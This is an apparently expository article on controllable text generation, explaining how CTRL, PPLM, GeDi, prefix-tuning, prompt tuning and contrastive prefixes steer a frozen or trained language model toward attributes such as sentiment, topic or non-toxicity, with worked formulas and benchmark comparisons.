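# Prefix and Prompt Tuning for Controllable Text Generation, and the Model Access They Require

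## Controlling a language model's output before 2021

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a given topic or freedom from insults. A language model continues text in the way its training data make likely, which does not guarantee that the output has the property. *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an aspect, which is a dimension of text such as sentiment, from an attribute, which is one value on that dimension, such as positive. Before 2021, researchers had three main ways to impose an attribute, each of which needed a lot of resources at some stage. In 2021, prefix-tuning and prompt tuning added another, which trains a small set of vectors to steer the model without changing its weights. All these methods intervene at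 particular points in the model's calculation, which can be shown with one short prompt.

### One prompt through a transformer

Qian and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "The book" and the completion "is good". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it produces two tokens here. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token during training, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of the same name with a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens and 1,280 numbers in each embedding.

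The two vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in CTRL. Text generation models usually use a decoder-only transformer, in which each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that each layer adds to the vector at each position. An attention block adds information from other positions, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on that position alone.

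Attention works with three further vectors per position. The layer multiplies the vector for "book" by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and it does the same for "The". It then compares the query of "book" with both keys and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The output at "book" is the average of the two values under those weights. In symbols, for position $t$ and every position $j$ up to $t$:

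$$w_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}w_{tj}\,v_j$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. Queries and keys determine how much one token draws on another, and values determine what information moves, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains. Each layer runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, and CTRL has 16 per layer.

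Since no position depends on later ones, the keys and values for "The book" stay valid when the text grows. Generation software therefore stores them for each layer in a key-value cache. When the model adds "is", it computes a query, a key and a value for that token only and compares the new query with the stored keys. The software does not keep old queries, because each is used only to compute the output at its own position. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), caching reduces the work at each step from an amount that grows with the square of the text's length to one that grows in proportion to it. However, the cache takes up memory, and Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that it can become the largest memory bottleneck in long texts.

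Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) observe in *Plug and Play Language Models* that earlier text affects later predictions only through the keys and values stored in the cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the cache as the model's memory state. Anyone who can write to the cache can therefore steer how the model continues a text without changing its weights.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

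$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of token is. When $T$ is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token; at high values, the probabilities become more equal. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, often after discarding all but the $k$ most likely. It adds the drawn token, say "is", to the text and runs the model again to draw the next, which may be "good".

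### Loss, gradients and frozen weights

Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers in its embeddings and matrices. Suppose a training text continues "The book" with "is", and the model gave "is" a probability of 0.25. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.39. If the probability had been 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A computer calculates the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For CTRL, Keskar and colleagues repeated this cycle 800,000 times.

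Freezing the weights means leaving them unchanged in the last step. The computer still works backwards through them, but it changes only other numbers, which can be outside the model itself, such as in the input vectors or the cache. A pretrained model used this way is called a base model.

### What counts as control, and how to measure it

A language model gives a probability $p(x)$ to each text $x$. Control asks for text from $p(x\mid a)$, the distribution of texts given an attribute $a$, and Dathathri and colleagues split that into two factors:

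$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ keeps the continuation fluent and tied to the prompt, and $p(a\mid x)$ favors text with the attribute. A method that optimizes only the attribute soon produces text that scores well on the classifier but reads badly. Milder failures are also common. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the prompt "The chicken" toward negative sentiment, one sample described a "chickenpox epidemic", which is fluent and negative but no longer about the chicken.

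Evaluations therefore need at least two measures. According to *LingGen* (2024), most papers in the field report both attribute accuracy and fluency. Qian and colleagues, for example, scored sentiment with a classifier they fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, and fluency with a larger model from the same family as the one being tested. They also asked crowd workers which completion read best and which best fitted the attribute.

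Attribute relevance is the share of generated texts that a classifier judges to have the intended attribute. (*LiFi* (Shi, Cai and Yang, 2024) calls this share "correctness" and uses "relevance" for the average probability that the classifier assigns.) The share depends heavily on the classifier. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) ran twelve systems on shared prompts and measured sentiment with three classifiers. The same texts from one system, GeDi, scored 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%.

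Lorandi and Belz also found that their scores correlated only weakly with the originally published ones (0.31 over eight pairs). This is largely because of one system, DExperts, which fell from a published score of 95.4% to 50.5%, roughly what a system with no control would score on a two-way test. Shi and colleagues, who also ran DExperts on neutral prompts, measured 91.4% toward positive and 94.6% toward negative, so a fault in Lorandi and Belz's rerun seems more likely than an inflated original score. Without DExperts, the correlation rises to about 0.74. Published scores are still an unreliable basis for ranking systems, though less so than the 0.31 correlation suggests.

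Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a reference model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower values are usually taken as a sign of better fluency. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that short texts tend to score worse than long ones, that punctuation alone can shift the score a good deal, and that repeated passages lower it. For example, CTRL had the lowest perplexity of any system in the topic tests by Lorandi and Belz, 17.9, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, against 59% or more for every other system. Low perplexity also does not mean that text resembles human writing. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found lower perplexity in ChatGPT's text than in people's.

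Human judges sometimes contradict both automatic measures. One variant of Dathathri and colleagues' method had a perplexity of 41.8, about the same as the unsteered model's 42.1, but its human fluency rating was 2.79 out of 5, down from 3.54. They also tested a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to write positively. A classifier judged 77.8% of its texts positive, while human annotators judged only 13.3% positive. The annotators saw those texts next to a rival system's, which may have lowered the figure. Side-by-side judging does distort scores. Dathathri and colleagues' full method scored 70.0% for sentiment when its texts appeared next to CTRL's and 61.1% when they appeared next to a simpler system's. But an effect like this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the classifier and the annotators.

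### Control codes, altered activations and a second model

Keskar and colleagues built control into the model from the start by putting a control code, a label such as "Reviews" or "Horror", before each training text. The model thus learned $p(x\mid c)$, the probability of a text given its code. To control the output, a user types a code before the prompt. For the prompt "A knife", the code "Horror" produced text about a scream and a spider, while "Reviews" produced text about a satisfied customer, with a rating of 4.0. Users can also combine codes. For example, "Reviews" followed by a rating of 1.0 produces complaints.

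Training a model with control codes takes a lot of computation. CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text for about two weeks, using 256 cores of Google's specialised chips. Even *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), a Swedish successor about a third of the size, took 11,907.6 GPU-hours, experiments included. Qian and colleagues count 55 codes in CTRL and object that the set is fixed, so adding an attribute requires more training. The codes also reproduce the style of the texts they were trained on. In *GeDi* (2020), Krause, Gotmare and colleagues had annotators rate continuations of book passages for positivity from 1 to 5. CTRL scored 2.86 when asked for positive text and 2.90 when asked for negative text, and about three in ten of its continuations looked like Amazon reviews, which its sentiment codes were trained on.

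The Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM, is the method that Dathathri and colleagues introduced. It keeps a base model frozen and alters the key-value cache during generation. A small attribute model, which can be a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier, estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute. PPLM then computes the gradient of that estimate with respect to the cache $H$ and adds a correction $\Delta H$:

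$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method evens out differences in gradient size. PPLM repeats the step 3 to 10 times for every token. To protect fluency, it also penalises departures from the base model's predictions and blends the altered probabilities with the original ones.

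With GPT-2 as the base model, annotators found 46.9% of steered texts on topic, up from 11.1% without steering. Sentiment was harder to control, and altering the cache raised accuracy only from 19.3% to 39.6%. Generating several unsteered texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest did slightly better, at 41.5%, and combining the two methods reached 73.7%. PPLM needs almost no training, since its sentiment classifier has only about a thousand parameters per attribute, but it generates text slowly. Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2, against 0.060 without steering. At those rates, a text of 256 tokens would take over 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds.

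GeDi, which Krause and colleagues proposed as a faster alternative, leaves the inside of the base model alone and changes only its next-token probabilities. A second, smaller model with control codes predicts the next token twice, once under the desired code $c$ and once under its opposite. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into the probability that the text would have the attribute if a given token came next, and GeDi multiplies that into the base model's own probability:

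$$P_w(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\propto P_{LM}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,P_\theta(c\mid x_t,x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

An exponent $\omega$ above 1 strengthens the guidance. Suppose that the text so far is "The book is", that nothing in it yet favours either sentiment, and that the second model gives "good" a probability of 0.20 under the positive code and 0.05 under the negative one. The chance of a positive text after "good" is then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 0.8. If "dull" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, the chance after "dull" is 0.2. With $\omega=2$, "good" gains a factor of 16 over "dull". A word such as "cinematic", which is about equally likely under both codes of a model trained on film reviews, gets about 0.5 and so no special boost. Because words typical of reviews in general get no special boost, GeDi can learn sentiment from film reviews and apply it to other kinds of prose. When Krause and colleagues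 generated positive text directly from their review-trained models, annotators thought that 55% to 61% of the continuations of book passages resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when the same models only guided GPT-2.

GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token and could both raise and lower positivity more than PPLM did. But it requires a second model, with 345 million parameters, that is trained on labelled text, runs beside the base model, and shares its tokenizer.

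### Four levels of access

These methods differ as much in the access the base model's owner must grant as in the resources they use. A developer who has the model's weights can use any of them, but customers of a hosted model are limited to those its interface supports.

| Level | What the user can send | What the user can read | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box access | Text or vectors, at any layer | Weights, activations, gradients, probabilities | Weights, activations, cache and running code |
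| Vector-input access | Text, or embedding vectors in place of tokens | The model's output, without weights or gradients | The input vectors |
| Score access | Text | Generated text and the probabilities of some or all next tokens | The input text, including the choice of each next token |
| Text-only access | Text | Generated text | The input text |

PPLM needs white-box access because it computes gradients and rewrites the cache at every token. GeDi needs only score access. Krause and colleagues say that it requires just the log-probabilities of the next token, and their published code includes a version that steers GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. GeDi would have fewer tokens to choose from if an interface returned probabilities for only a few. CTRL's developers had to train every weight, but text-only access is enough for users, who steer the model by typing a code in front of the prompt.

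## 2021: prefix-tuning and prompt tuning

PPLM steers a model by rewriting its key-value cache, but it has to compute a new correction for every token. Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang (2021) introduced in *Prefix-Tuning*, instead trains a small block of keys and values once for each task. The software loads this block at the start of the cache whenever it runs the model on that task. Li and Liang wanted a replacement for fine-tuning that needs less storage. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the developer has to keep a full copy of the model for every task. At 32 bits per number, a copy of GPT-2 medium takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, while a ten-position prefix for it takes up about two megabytes. A few months later, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, presented prompt tuning, a simpler version that trains vectors only at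 the input layer.

### Training a prefix

Normally, the model computes every key and value in the cache from a token. Prefix-tuning makes an exception for the first few positions. Let $h_i$ stand for everything the cache holds at position $i$, across all layers. Then:

$$h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position}\\[2pt] \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i,\,h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

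Here $P_\theta$ is a table of trainable numbers with one row per prefix position, $\phi$ stands for the frozen weights, and $z_i$ is the token at position $i$. At a prefix position, the software copies a row of the table into the cache. At every other position, the model calculates as usual, but its attention blocks use all earlier positions, so the prefix affects everything that follows. Li and Liang call the prefix positions "virtual tokens" because later tokens attend to them as if they were real. However, each layer has its own trained numbers, and there may be no sequence of words that would produce them.

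Suppose the task is to turn the table entry "name: The Eagle, food: Chinese" into the sentence "The Eagle serves Chinese food". The software loads the current prefix, runs the entry and the sentence through the model, and records the probability that the model gave to each token of the sentence. Training looks for the prefix that makes these probabilities as high as possible:

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{i\in Y}\log p_{\phi,\theta}(z_i\mid h_{<i})$$

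The sum runs over $Y$, the positions of the output sentence, and leaves out the table entry because the user always supplies it. The objective is the same as in fine-tuning, but training changes only the numbers in $P_\theta$. This still requires gradients, so training a prefix takes more access to the model than using one.

Li and Liang found that changing $P_\theta$ directly made training unstable and the results slightly worse. They therefore generated each row from a shorter trainable row $P'_\theta[i]$, using a small feed-forward network:

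$$P_\theta[i]=\mathrm{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i])$$

This step is called reparametrization. After training, the developer runs the network once, saves the rows it produces and discards the network. The network can be much larger than the prefix. For table-to-text tasks, the shorter rows had 512 numbers. A full row for GPT-2 medium has 49,152, so a layer that maps one to the other has about 25 million weights, roughly 50 times as many as a ten-position prefix. The small parameter counts that papers report for prefix-tuning thus describe what the developer stores, and training involves many more. In *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a survey of methods that train few parameters, Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) warn that papers often don't make clear which count they mean.

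It is less clear why the extra network helps. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that it ties the keys to the values, because both come from the same short row, and that this shared structure reduces the number of examples needed to estimate them well. But in *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) did without the network. They initialized the keys and values from the cache of a real text and trained them directly. A good starting point may therefore provide much of the network's benefit.

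Li and Liang had also noticed that the prefix's starting values matter when training examples are scarce. They initialized the prefix with the keys and values that the base model computes for real words, which gave higher and less variable scores than random numbers did, even when the words were unrelated to the task, such as "elephant". With the full training set, the choice of initialization made no difference. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) found that the content of the starting text also matters for the document caches that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced. Initializing each cache from the document it was meant to represent, instead of from an arbitrary text, cut the initial loss by about half and the final loss by about 10%.

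The size of a prefix follows from the shape of the model. GPT-2 medium has 345 million parameters and 24 layers, and at each layer a position has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each. Ten prefix positions therefore need

$$10\times 24\times 2\times 1{,}024=491{,}520$$

numbers, or about 0.14% of the model's size. Li and Liang used ten positions for one of their table-to-text datasets, DART, but only five (245,760 numbers) for the better-known E2E. Longer prefixes helped only up to a point. Scores rose until about 10 positions on table-to-text and about 200 on summarization, and then fell slightly.

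### What a prefix does inside one attention head

A prefix adds more keys and values to the weighted average that each attention head computes. Let $s_p$ be the current query's score for prefix position $p$, and $s_j$ its score for text position $j$, where a score is the product $q\cdot k/\sqrt{d}$. Write $A=\sum_p e^{s_p}$ for the prefix's total and $B=\sum_j e^{s_j}$ for the text's total. The output of the head is then

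$$\frac{\sum_p e^{s_p}v_p+\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{A+B}$$

Multiplying and dividing the prefix terms by $A$, and the text terms by $B$, splits this into two averages:

$$\text{output}=\lambda\,\underbrace{\sum_p\frac{e^{s_p}}{A}v_p}_{\text{attention over the prefix}}+(1-\lambda)\,\underbrace{\sum_j\frac{e^{s_j}}{B}v_j}_{\text{attention over the text}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{A}{A+B}$$

He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. The average over the text is the output the head would produce for the same query and text without a prefix. The prefix mixes in its own vector, weighted by $\lambda$, the prefix's share of the softmax.

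For example, if one prefix position has a score of 1 and two text positions have scores of 0, then $A=e^1\approx 2.72$ and $B=1+1=2$, so the prefix's share is $2.72/4.72\approx 0.58$. The weight of each text position falls from 0.50 to 0.21. If the values are single numbers (10 for the prefix, 2 and 4 for the text), the head outputs 3 without the prefix and $0.58\times 10+0.42\times 3\approx 7$ with it.

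The share depends on the query, so it changes from token to token. If the next token's query gives the prefix a score of −2 and the text positions 0 again, the share drops to 0.06 and the output is about 3.4. A prefix can therefore affect the output strongly at some points in a sentence and hardly at all at others, although its own numbers never change. Giving more weight to the prefix also leaves less for the text. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) attributes the method's poor results on newer models to this trade-off.

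In the formula, the prefix keys determine when the prefix acts and which of its values counts most, while the values determine the direction in which it pushes the output. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) found a similar division in trained caches. The keys took on a stable routing role, the values absorbed most of the content, and keys trained for one task could be used in another. To test how much the weighting by $\lambda$ contributes, He and colleagues replaced the weighted mix with plain addition of the prefix's vector. On a translation task with 30 prefix positions, the score fell only from 35.2 to 34.9, so most of the benefit in that test came from the added vector itself.

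This describes a single head. GPT-2 medium has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, and each head has its own share. The effects also build on one another because each layer computes its queries, keys and values from the previous layer's output, as Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReasonCACHE*. By the upper layers, the representation of the text itself has changed without any change to the model's weights.

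### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning keeps the virtual tokens but trains them only where text enters the model. The software looks up the embeddings of the real tokens as usual, puts a few trained vectors in front of them, and passes the whole sequence through the frozen layers:

$$[P_e;\,X_e]\in\mathbb{R}^{(p+n)\times e}$$

$P_e$ holds the $p$ trained vectors, $X_e$ holds the embeddings of the $n$ real tokens, and $e$ is the length of an embedding. The keys and values of the virtual tokens then come from the model's own matrices, as they do for words. Lester and colleagues worked with T5, a family of Google models in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. The largest, T5-XXL, has 11 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of five virtual tokens has

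$$5\times 4{,}096=20{,}480$$

numbers. Their experiments mostly used 100 virtual tokens, or 409,600 numbers, which is still less than a twenty-thousandth of the model. They needed no reparametrization network. Their default was to start the vectors from the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "true" and "false", and to fill any remaining positions with common words.

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks such as answering yes/no questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With small models, prompt tuning scored well below full tuning, which trains all the weights. The gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters. Even T5-Large with a soft prompt beat GPT-3 with a handwritten prompt that included examples, although GPT-3 is over 220 times larger.

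Larger models were also less sensitive to how the soft prompt was set up. Most model sizes needed more than one virtual token to do well, but T5-XXL needed only one. Random initialization hurt the smaller models but made no difference to the largest. Lester and colleagues infer that larger models need less signal to change their behavior.

The kind of pretraining also mattered. T5 had learned to fill gaps in text marked with special tokens but not to continue a passage, so Lester and colleagues trained it on ordinary continuation for another 100,000 steps before freezing it. Without that step, several mid-sized models never learned to output a valid answer on many tasks and scored zero. A soft prompt works best when the frozen model already writes ordinary text, as GPT-type models do.

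Lialin and colleagues later got much worse results from prompt tuning with T5. They averaged accuracy on three SuperGLUE tasks with a summarization score. Prompt tuning scored 9.0 on a model of 0.7 billion parameters and 8.4 on one of 3 billion, while full tuning scored 67.2 and 74.8. They attribute this to slow convergence, but their setup made convergence unlikely. They trained on the SuperGLUE tasks for three passes through the data or at least 100 steps, whereas Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps. The highest learning rate they tried was 0.001, while Lester and colleagues used 0.3. The result suggests that soft prompts are hard to train with ordinary settings, but it is weak evidence about how well they perform when fully trained.

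Two related methods, P-tuning and P-tuning v2, are easy to confuse. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2021) introduced P-tuning, which places trained input vectors at several points in a template, around the words of the input. For SuperGLUE, it also trained the base model's weights. The method in *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji et al., 2021) is essentially prefix-tuning adapted to language understanding, with trained vectors at every layer and a frozen model. Using vectors at every layer made a large difference in small models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, a model with 355 million parameters scored 62.3% with input-layer vectors, 84.8% with vectors at every layer and 86.9% with full tuning. With a 10-billion-parameter model, all three scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

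### From hard prompts to prefixes

Li and Liang rank the methods by expressive power, meaning the range of effects each can have on the model. Hard prompts come lowest, soft prompts next and prefixes highest, because each can imitate the one below it. A developer can turn any hard prompt into a soft prompt by copying the embeddings of its words, and any soft prompt into a prefix by running it through the frozen model and saving the resulting keys and values. These conversions can't always be reversed, because most soft prompts match no sequence of words and, as Gupta and colleagues note, a prefix can contain keys and values that no input embedding would produce.

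The amount that training can adjust grows accordingly. For ten positions in GPT-2 medium:

| Method | What can vary | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | Which token stands at each position | 10 choices from about 50,000 tokens |
| Soft prompt | One embedding per position | 10,240 numbers |
| Prefix | A key and a value per position at each layer | 491,520 numbers |

*Prefix-Tuning* compared prefixes with soft prompts on E2E, where the model has to describe a restaurant from a table of facts. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many word sequences the output shares with descriptions written by people. A prefix scored 69.7, and a soft prompt of ten trained vectors at the input layer scored 62.2. The prefix had many more trainable numbers, but a longer soft prompt did not close the gap, since one with twenty vectors scored 61.9. The soft prompt seems to have scored lower because it did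 not directly influence the deeper layers.

The position of the trained keys and values also matters. When Li and Liang placed them between the table and the description instead of in front of both, the best score was 67.9. Their explanation is that vectors in the middle can affect only how the model generates the description, while vectors at the start also affect how it processes the table.

The ranking has two limitations. It compares the best settings that exist for each method, and training may not find them. Very long prefixes, for example, scored worse than shorter ones despite having more parameters to adjust. The ranking also strictly holds only for decoder-only models, in which virtual tokens at the start of the context cannot draw on the text after them. In T5's encoder, every position can draw on every other, so the model can update its representation of a soft prompt for each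 input, as Lester and colleagues point out. A prefix with fixed keys and values cannot adapt to the input in this way.

### How prefixes compared with fine-tuning

On the full E2E dataset, prefix-tuning scored 69.7 BLEU, slightly above the 68.2 that Li and Liang got from fine-tuning the same model, GPT-2 medium. With training sets of only 50 to 500 examples, prefix-tuning led by a wider margin, 2.9 BLEU points on average, though the gap shrank as the number of examples grew. Prefix-tuning was also more factually accurate in their sample outputs. For one restaurant with an average customer rating, models fine-tuned on 100 and 200 examples described the rating as low, while the corresponding prefixes produced the correct rating.

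Prefix-tuning did best relative to fine-tuning on unfamiliar topics. WebNLG, another table-to-text dataset, includes test examples from categories that are not in the training data. On those, prefix-tuning scored 45.6 BLEU and fine-tuning 27.7, while on familiar categories fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 64.2 to 62.9. Prefix-tuning also led, but by much less, when Li and Liang trained summarizers on news articles and tested them on sports articles. It scored 31.5 and fine-tuning 30.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a summary shares with a reference.

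The cause is probably the frozen model rather than the prefix itself. Adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, scored higher than the prefix on the unfamiliar WebNLG categories, at 48.3. Li and Liang also conclude that leaving the weights alone helps a model extrapolate. Results from prompt tuning partly support this. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions about school textbooks, where the soft prompt scored 66.8 and full tuning 54.3. But full tuning was ahead by one or two points on two of the six unfamiliar datasets. This kind of transfer is useful for attribute control because a developer who trains a prefix on film reviews will usually want it to work on other subjects.

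Prefix-tuning was weakest on summarization. Li and Liang tested it with BART, an encoder-decoder model, on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Fine-tuning had a ROUGE-L score of 37.25, while a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model scored 36.05 and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. They suggest that the task may be harder for a prefix because the articles are on average 17 times as long as the tables, there is more training data for fine-tuning to use, and the model has to work out what is important in the article.

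He et al. found a similar gap when they repeated the comparison, with a 200-position prefix scoring 35.51 and fine-tuning 36.83. Prompt tuning scored only 30.83, which fits the finding that it does poorly with small models. On English-to-Romanian translation, fine-tuning reached a BLEU score of 37.3, the prefix 35.6 and prompt tuning 21.0. Making the prefix larger did not close the gap. He et al. therefore warn that good results on benchmarks they consider simple, such as E2E, may not carry over to harder ones. Prefixes also did poorly in the short training runs by Lialin et al., scoring 51.9 on the largest T5 against 73.3 for full tuning, though slow convergence explains at least part of that difference.

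These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Li and Liang tested prefixes only on models with under a billion parameters, as did He and colleagues. LoRA, which trains small matrices that are added to the model's weights, has since become the standard way to adapt a model with limited compute. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe prefix-tuning as the less popular technique, but their own results are part of a recent revival. They trained caches to stand in for long documents and matched the quality of putting the whole document in the context, using 38.6 times less memory. The trained caches also did better than LoRA in their tests.

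Gupta and colleagues applied prefix-tuning to reasoning tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, prefix-tuning scored 41.9%, higher than both LoRA and full fine-tuning, while prompt tuning improved accuracy only modestly. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy with prefix-tuning stayed at the base model's level of about 13%. Prompt tuning can thus do worse than prefix-tuning even in a fairly large model when the task is hard enough.

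These experiments tested whether a frozen model could learn a task, such as describing a restaurant or answering a question, and scored its output against reference texts or correct answers. None of them tested attribute control, but the same training objective can be used for it. Training on positive reviews instead of restaurant descriptions produces a prefix that makes positive text more likely.

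## 2022 to 2026: steering toward one attribute with contrasting prefixes

When a developer trains a prefix only on positive reviews, the training data contain no examples of what the model should avoid. This matters most for attributes defined by what the text avoids, such as non-toxicity. When Qian and colleagues trained a prefix only on non-toxic text, the toxicity of GPT-2 medium's continuations fell only from 57.4% to 51.7%. Most words in polite comments also occur in rude ones, so a model can match polite comments closely and still produce an insult when the prompt leads toward one.

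Their solution is to train the prefixes for all the attributes of an aspect together. A positive review then trains the positive prefix to make similar text more likely and the negative prefix to make it less likely.

### Training prefixes against each other

Let $H_y$ be the prefix for attribute $y$. For a text $x$ labelled $y$, the loss has two parts:

$$L=\omega_1L_{LM}+\omega_2L_d$$

$$L_{LM}=-\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},H_y),\qquad L_d=-\log\frac{p(y)\,p(x\mid H_y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,p(x\mid H_{y'})}$$

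The first part, the language-model loss, is the ordinary prefix-tuning objective. The second is the discriminative loss. The fraction inside it is the probability that the text has attribute $y$, calculated with Bayes' rule from how well the model predicts the text with each prefix. Qian and colleagues treat all attributes as equally common, so $p(y)$ and $p(y')$ cancel.

Suppose a positive review has a log-probability of −40 with the positive prefix and −42 with the negative one. Then:

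$$\frac{e^{-40}}{e^{-40}+e^{-42}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.881,\qquad L_d=-\log 0.881\approx 0.127$$

Only the difference of 2 matters, so log-probabilities of −400 and −402 would give the same result. If both prefixes predicted the review equally well, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.693. With a difference of 6, the loss would be about 0.002, so this part of the loss has almost no effect on training when the correct prefix already makes a text much more likely than the other prefix does.

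Qian and colleagues set the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, so the total loss for this review is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0.127, or about 32.03. The discriminative part contributes less than a thousandth of that, but it alone determines how a positive review changes the negative prefix, because the other part doesn't depend on that prefix.

GeDi applies the same rule at every step of generation, while contrastive prefixes need it only during training. Training them takes more computation than training a single prefix, because the model has to process each text once with every prefix (14 times for 14 topics). Afterwards, the developer stores only the prefixes. Fourteen prefixes of ten positions each contain about 6.9 million numbers, or 2% of GPT-2 medium's size.

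### Training without labels

Qian and colleagues also tried to train prefixes on unlabelled text. The software then has to work out which prefix each text belongs to, so the index of the prefix becomes a hidden variable, $z$. An encoder, which consists of a pretrained GPT-2 and one extra layer, turns the text into a vector and measures its distance from every prefix:

$$q(z\mid x)=\mathrm{GS}\bigl(-\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(x)-H\rVert_2,\ \tau\bigr)$$

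The closer a prefix is to the encoded text, the more likely the software is to choose it. Choosing one prefix outright would block the gradient, because a small change in the distances usually leaves the choice the same. Gumbel-Softmax (GS) avoids this problem by adding random noise to the scores and converting them into weights that nearly select one prefix but still change smoothly. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the weights closer to an outright choice.

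The frozen model then has to reproduce the text with the chosen prefix. One extra loss term pulls the encoder's choices toward equal probabilities, and another takes the place of the discriminative loss:

$$L_c=\max\bigl(m-\lVert p(z\mid x)-p(\bar z\mid x)\rVert_2,\ 0\bigr)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the opposite prefix, and the two probabilities again come from Bayes' rule. The loss is zero when they differ by at least the margin $m$. With a margin of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.09, while 0.8 and 0.2 give zero. After training, someone has to read sample outputs to find out which prefix stands for which attribute.

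This worked for toxicity, which fell to 17.6%. Without the margin loss, toxicity stayed at 60.1%. For sentiment, only the positive prefix worked. It raised attribute relevance from 56.2% to 77.6%, but the negative prefix scored 40.7%, slightly below the unsteered model's 43.8%. Qian and colleagues suspect that the encoder sorted the reviews by something other than sentiment, because positive and negative reviews differ more subtly than toxic and normal comments do. Nothing in the loss refers to sentiment, so any split that helps predict the reviews will lower the loss.

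### Results on GPT-2 medium

For the main tests, Qian and colleagues trained prefixes of ten positions on labelled text. The sentiment prefixes used 11,250 film reviews from IMDb. The topic prefixes used AGNews, which has four news topics, and DBPedia, which has 14 categories. As a simple alternative, they put a written instruction such as "This is a positive review:" in front of the prompt. The table gives attribute relevance in percent, with perplexity in brackets. The toxicity column gives toxicity instead, so lower is better.

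| Method | Negative | Positive | Toxicity | AGNews topics | DBPedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.8 (14) | 56.2 (14) | 57.4 (37) | 25.0 (14) | 7.2 (14) |
| Written instruction | 71.6 (15) | 74.4 (15) | 62.3 (39) | 69.7 (15) | 46.6 (16) |
| PPLM | 54.0 (14) | 82.7 (16) | 30.0 (149) | – | – |
| GeDi | 96.7 (151) | 96.0 (106) | 20.5 (166) | 96.4 (119) | – |
| Ordinary prefixes | 65.1 (14) | 75.5 (14) | 51.7 (79) | 85.5 (24) | 56.5 (25) |
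| Contrastive prefixes | 79.9 (14) | 83.3 (14) | 21.7 (85) | 91.6 (23) | 90.3 (35) |

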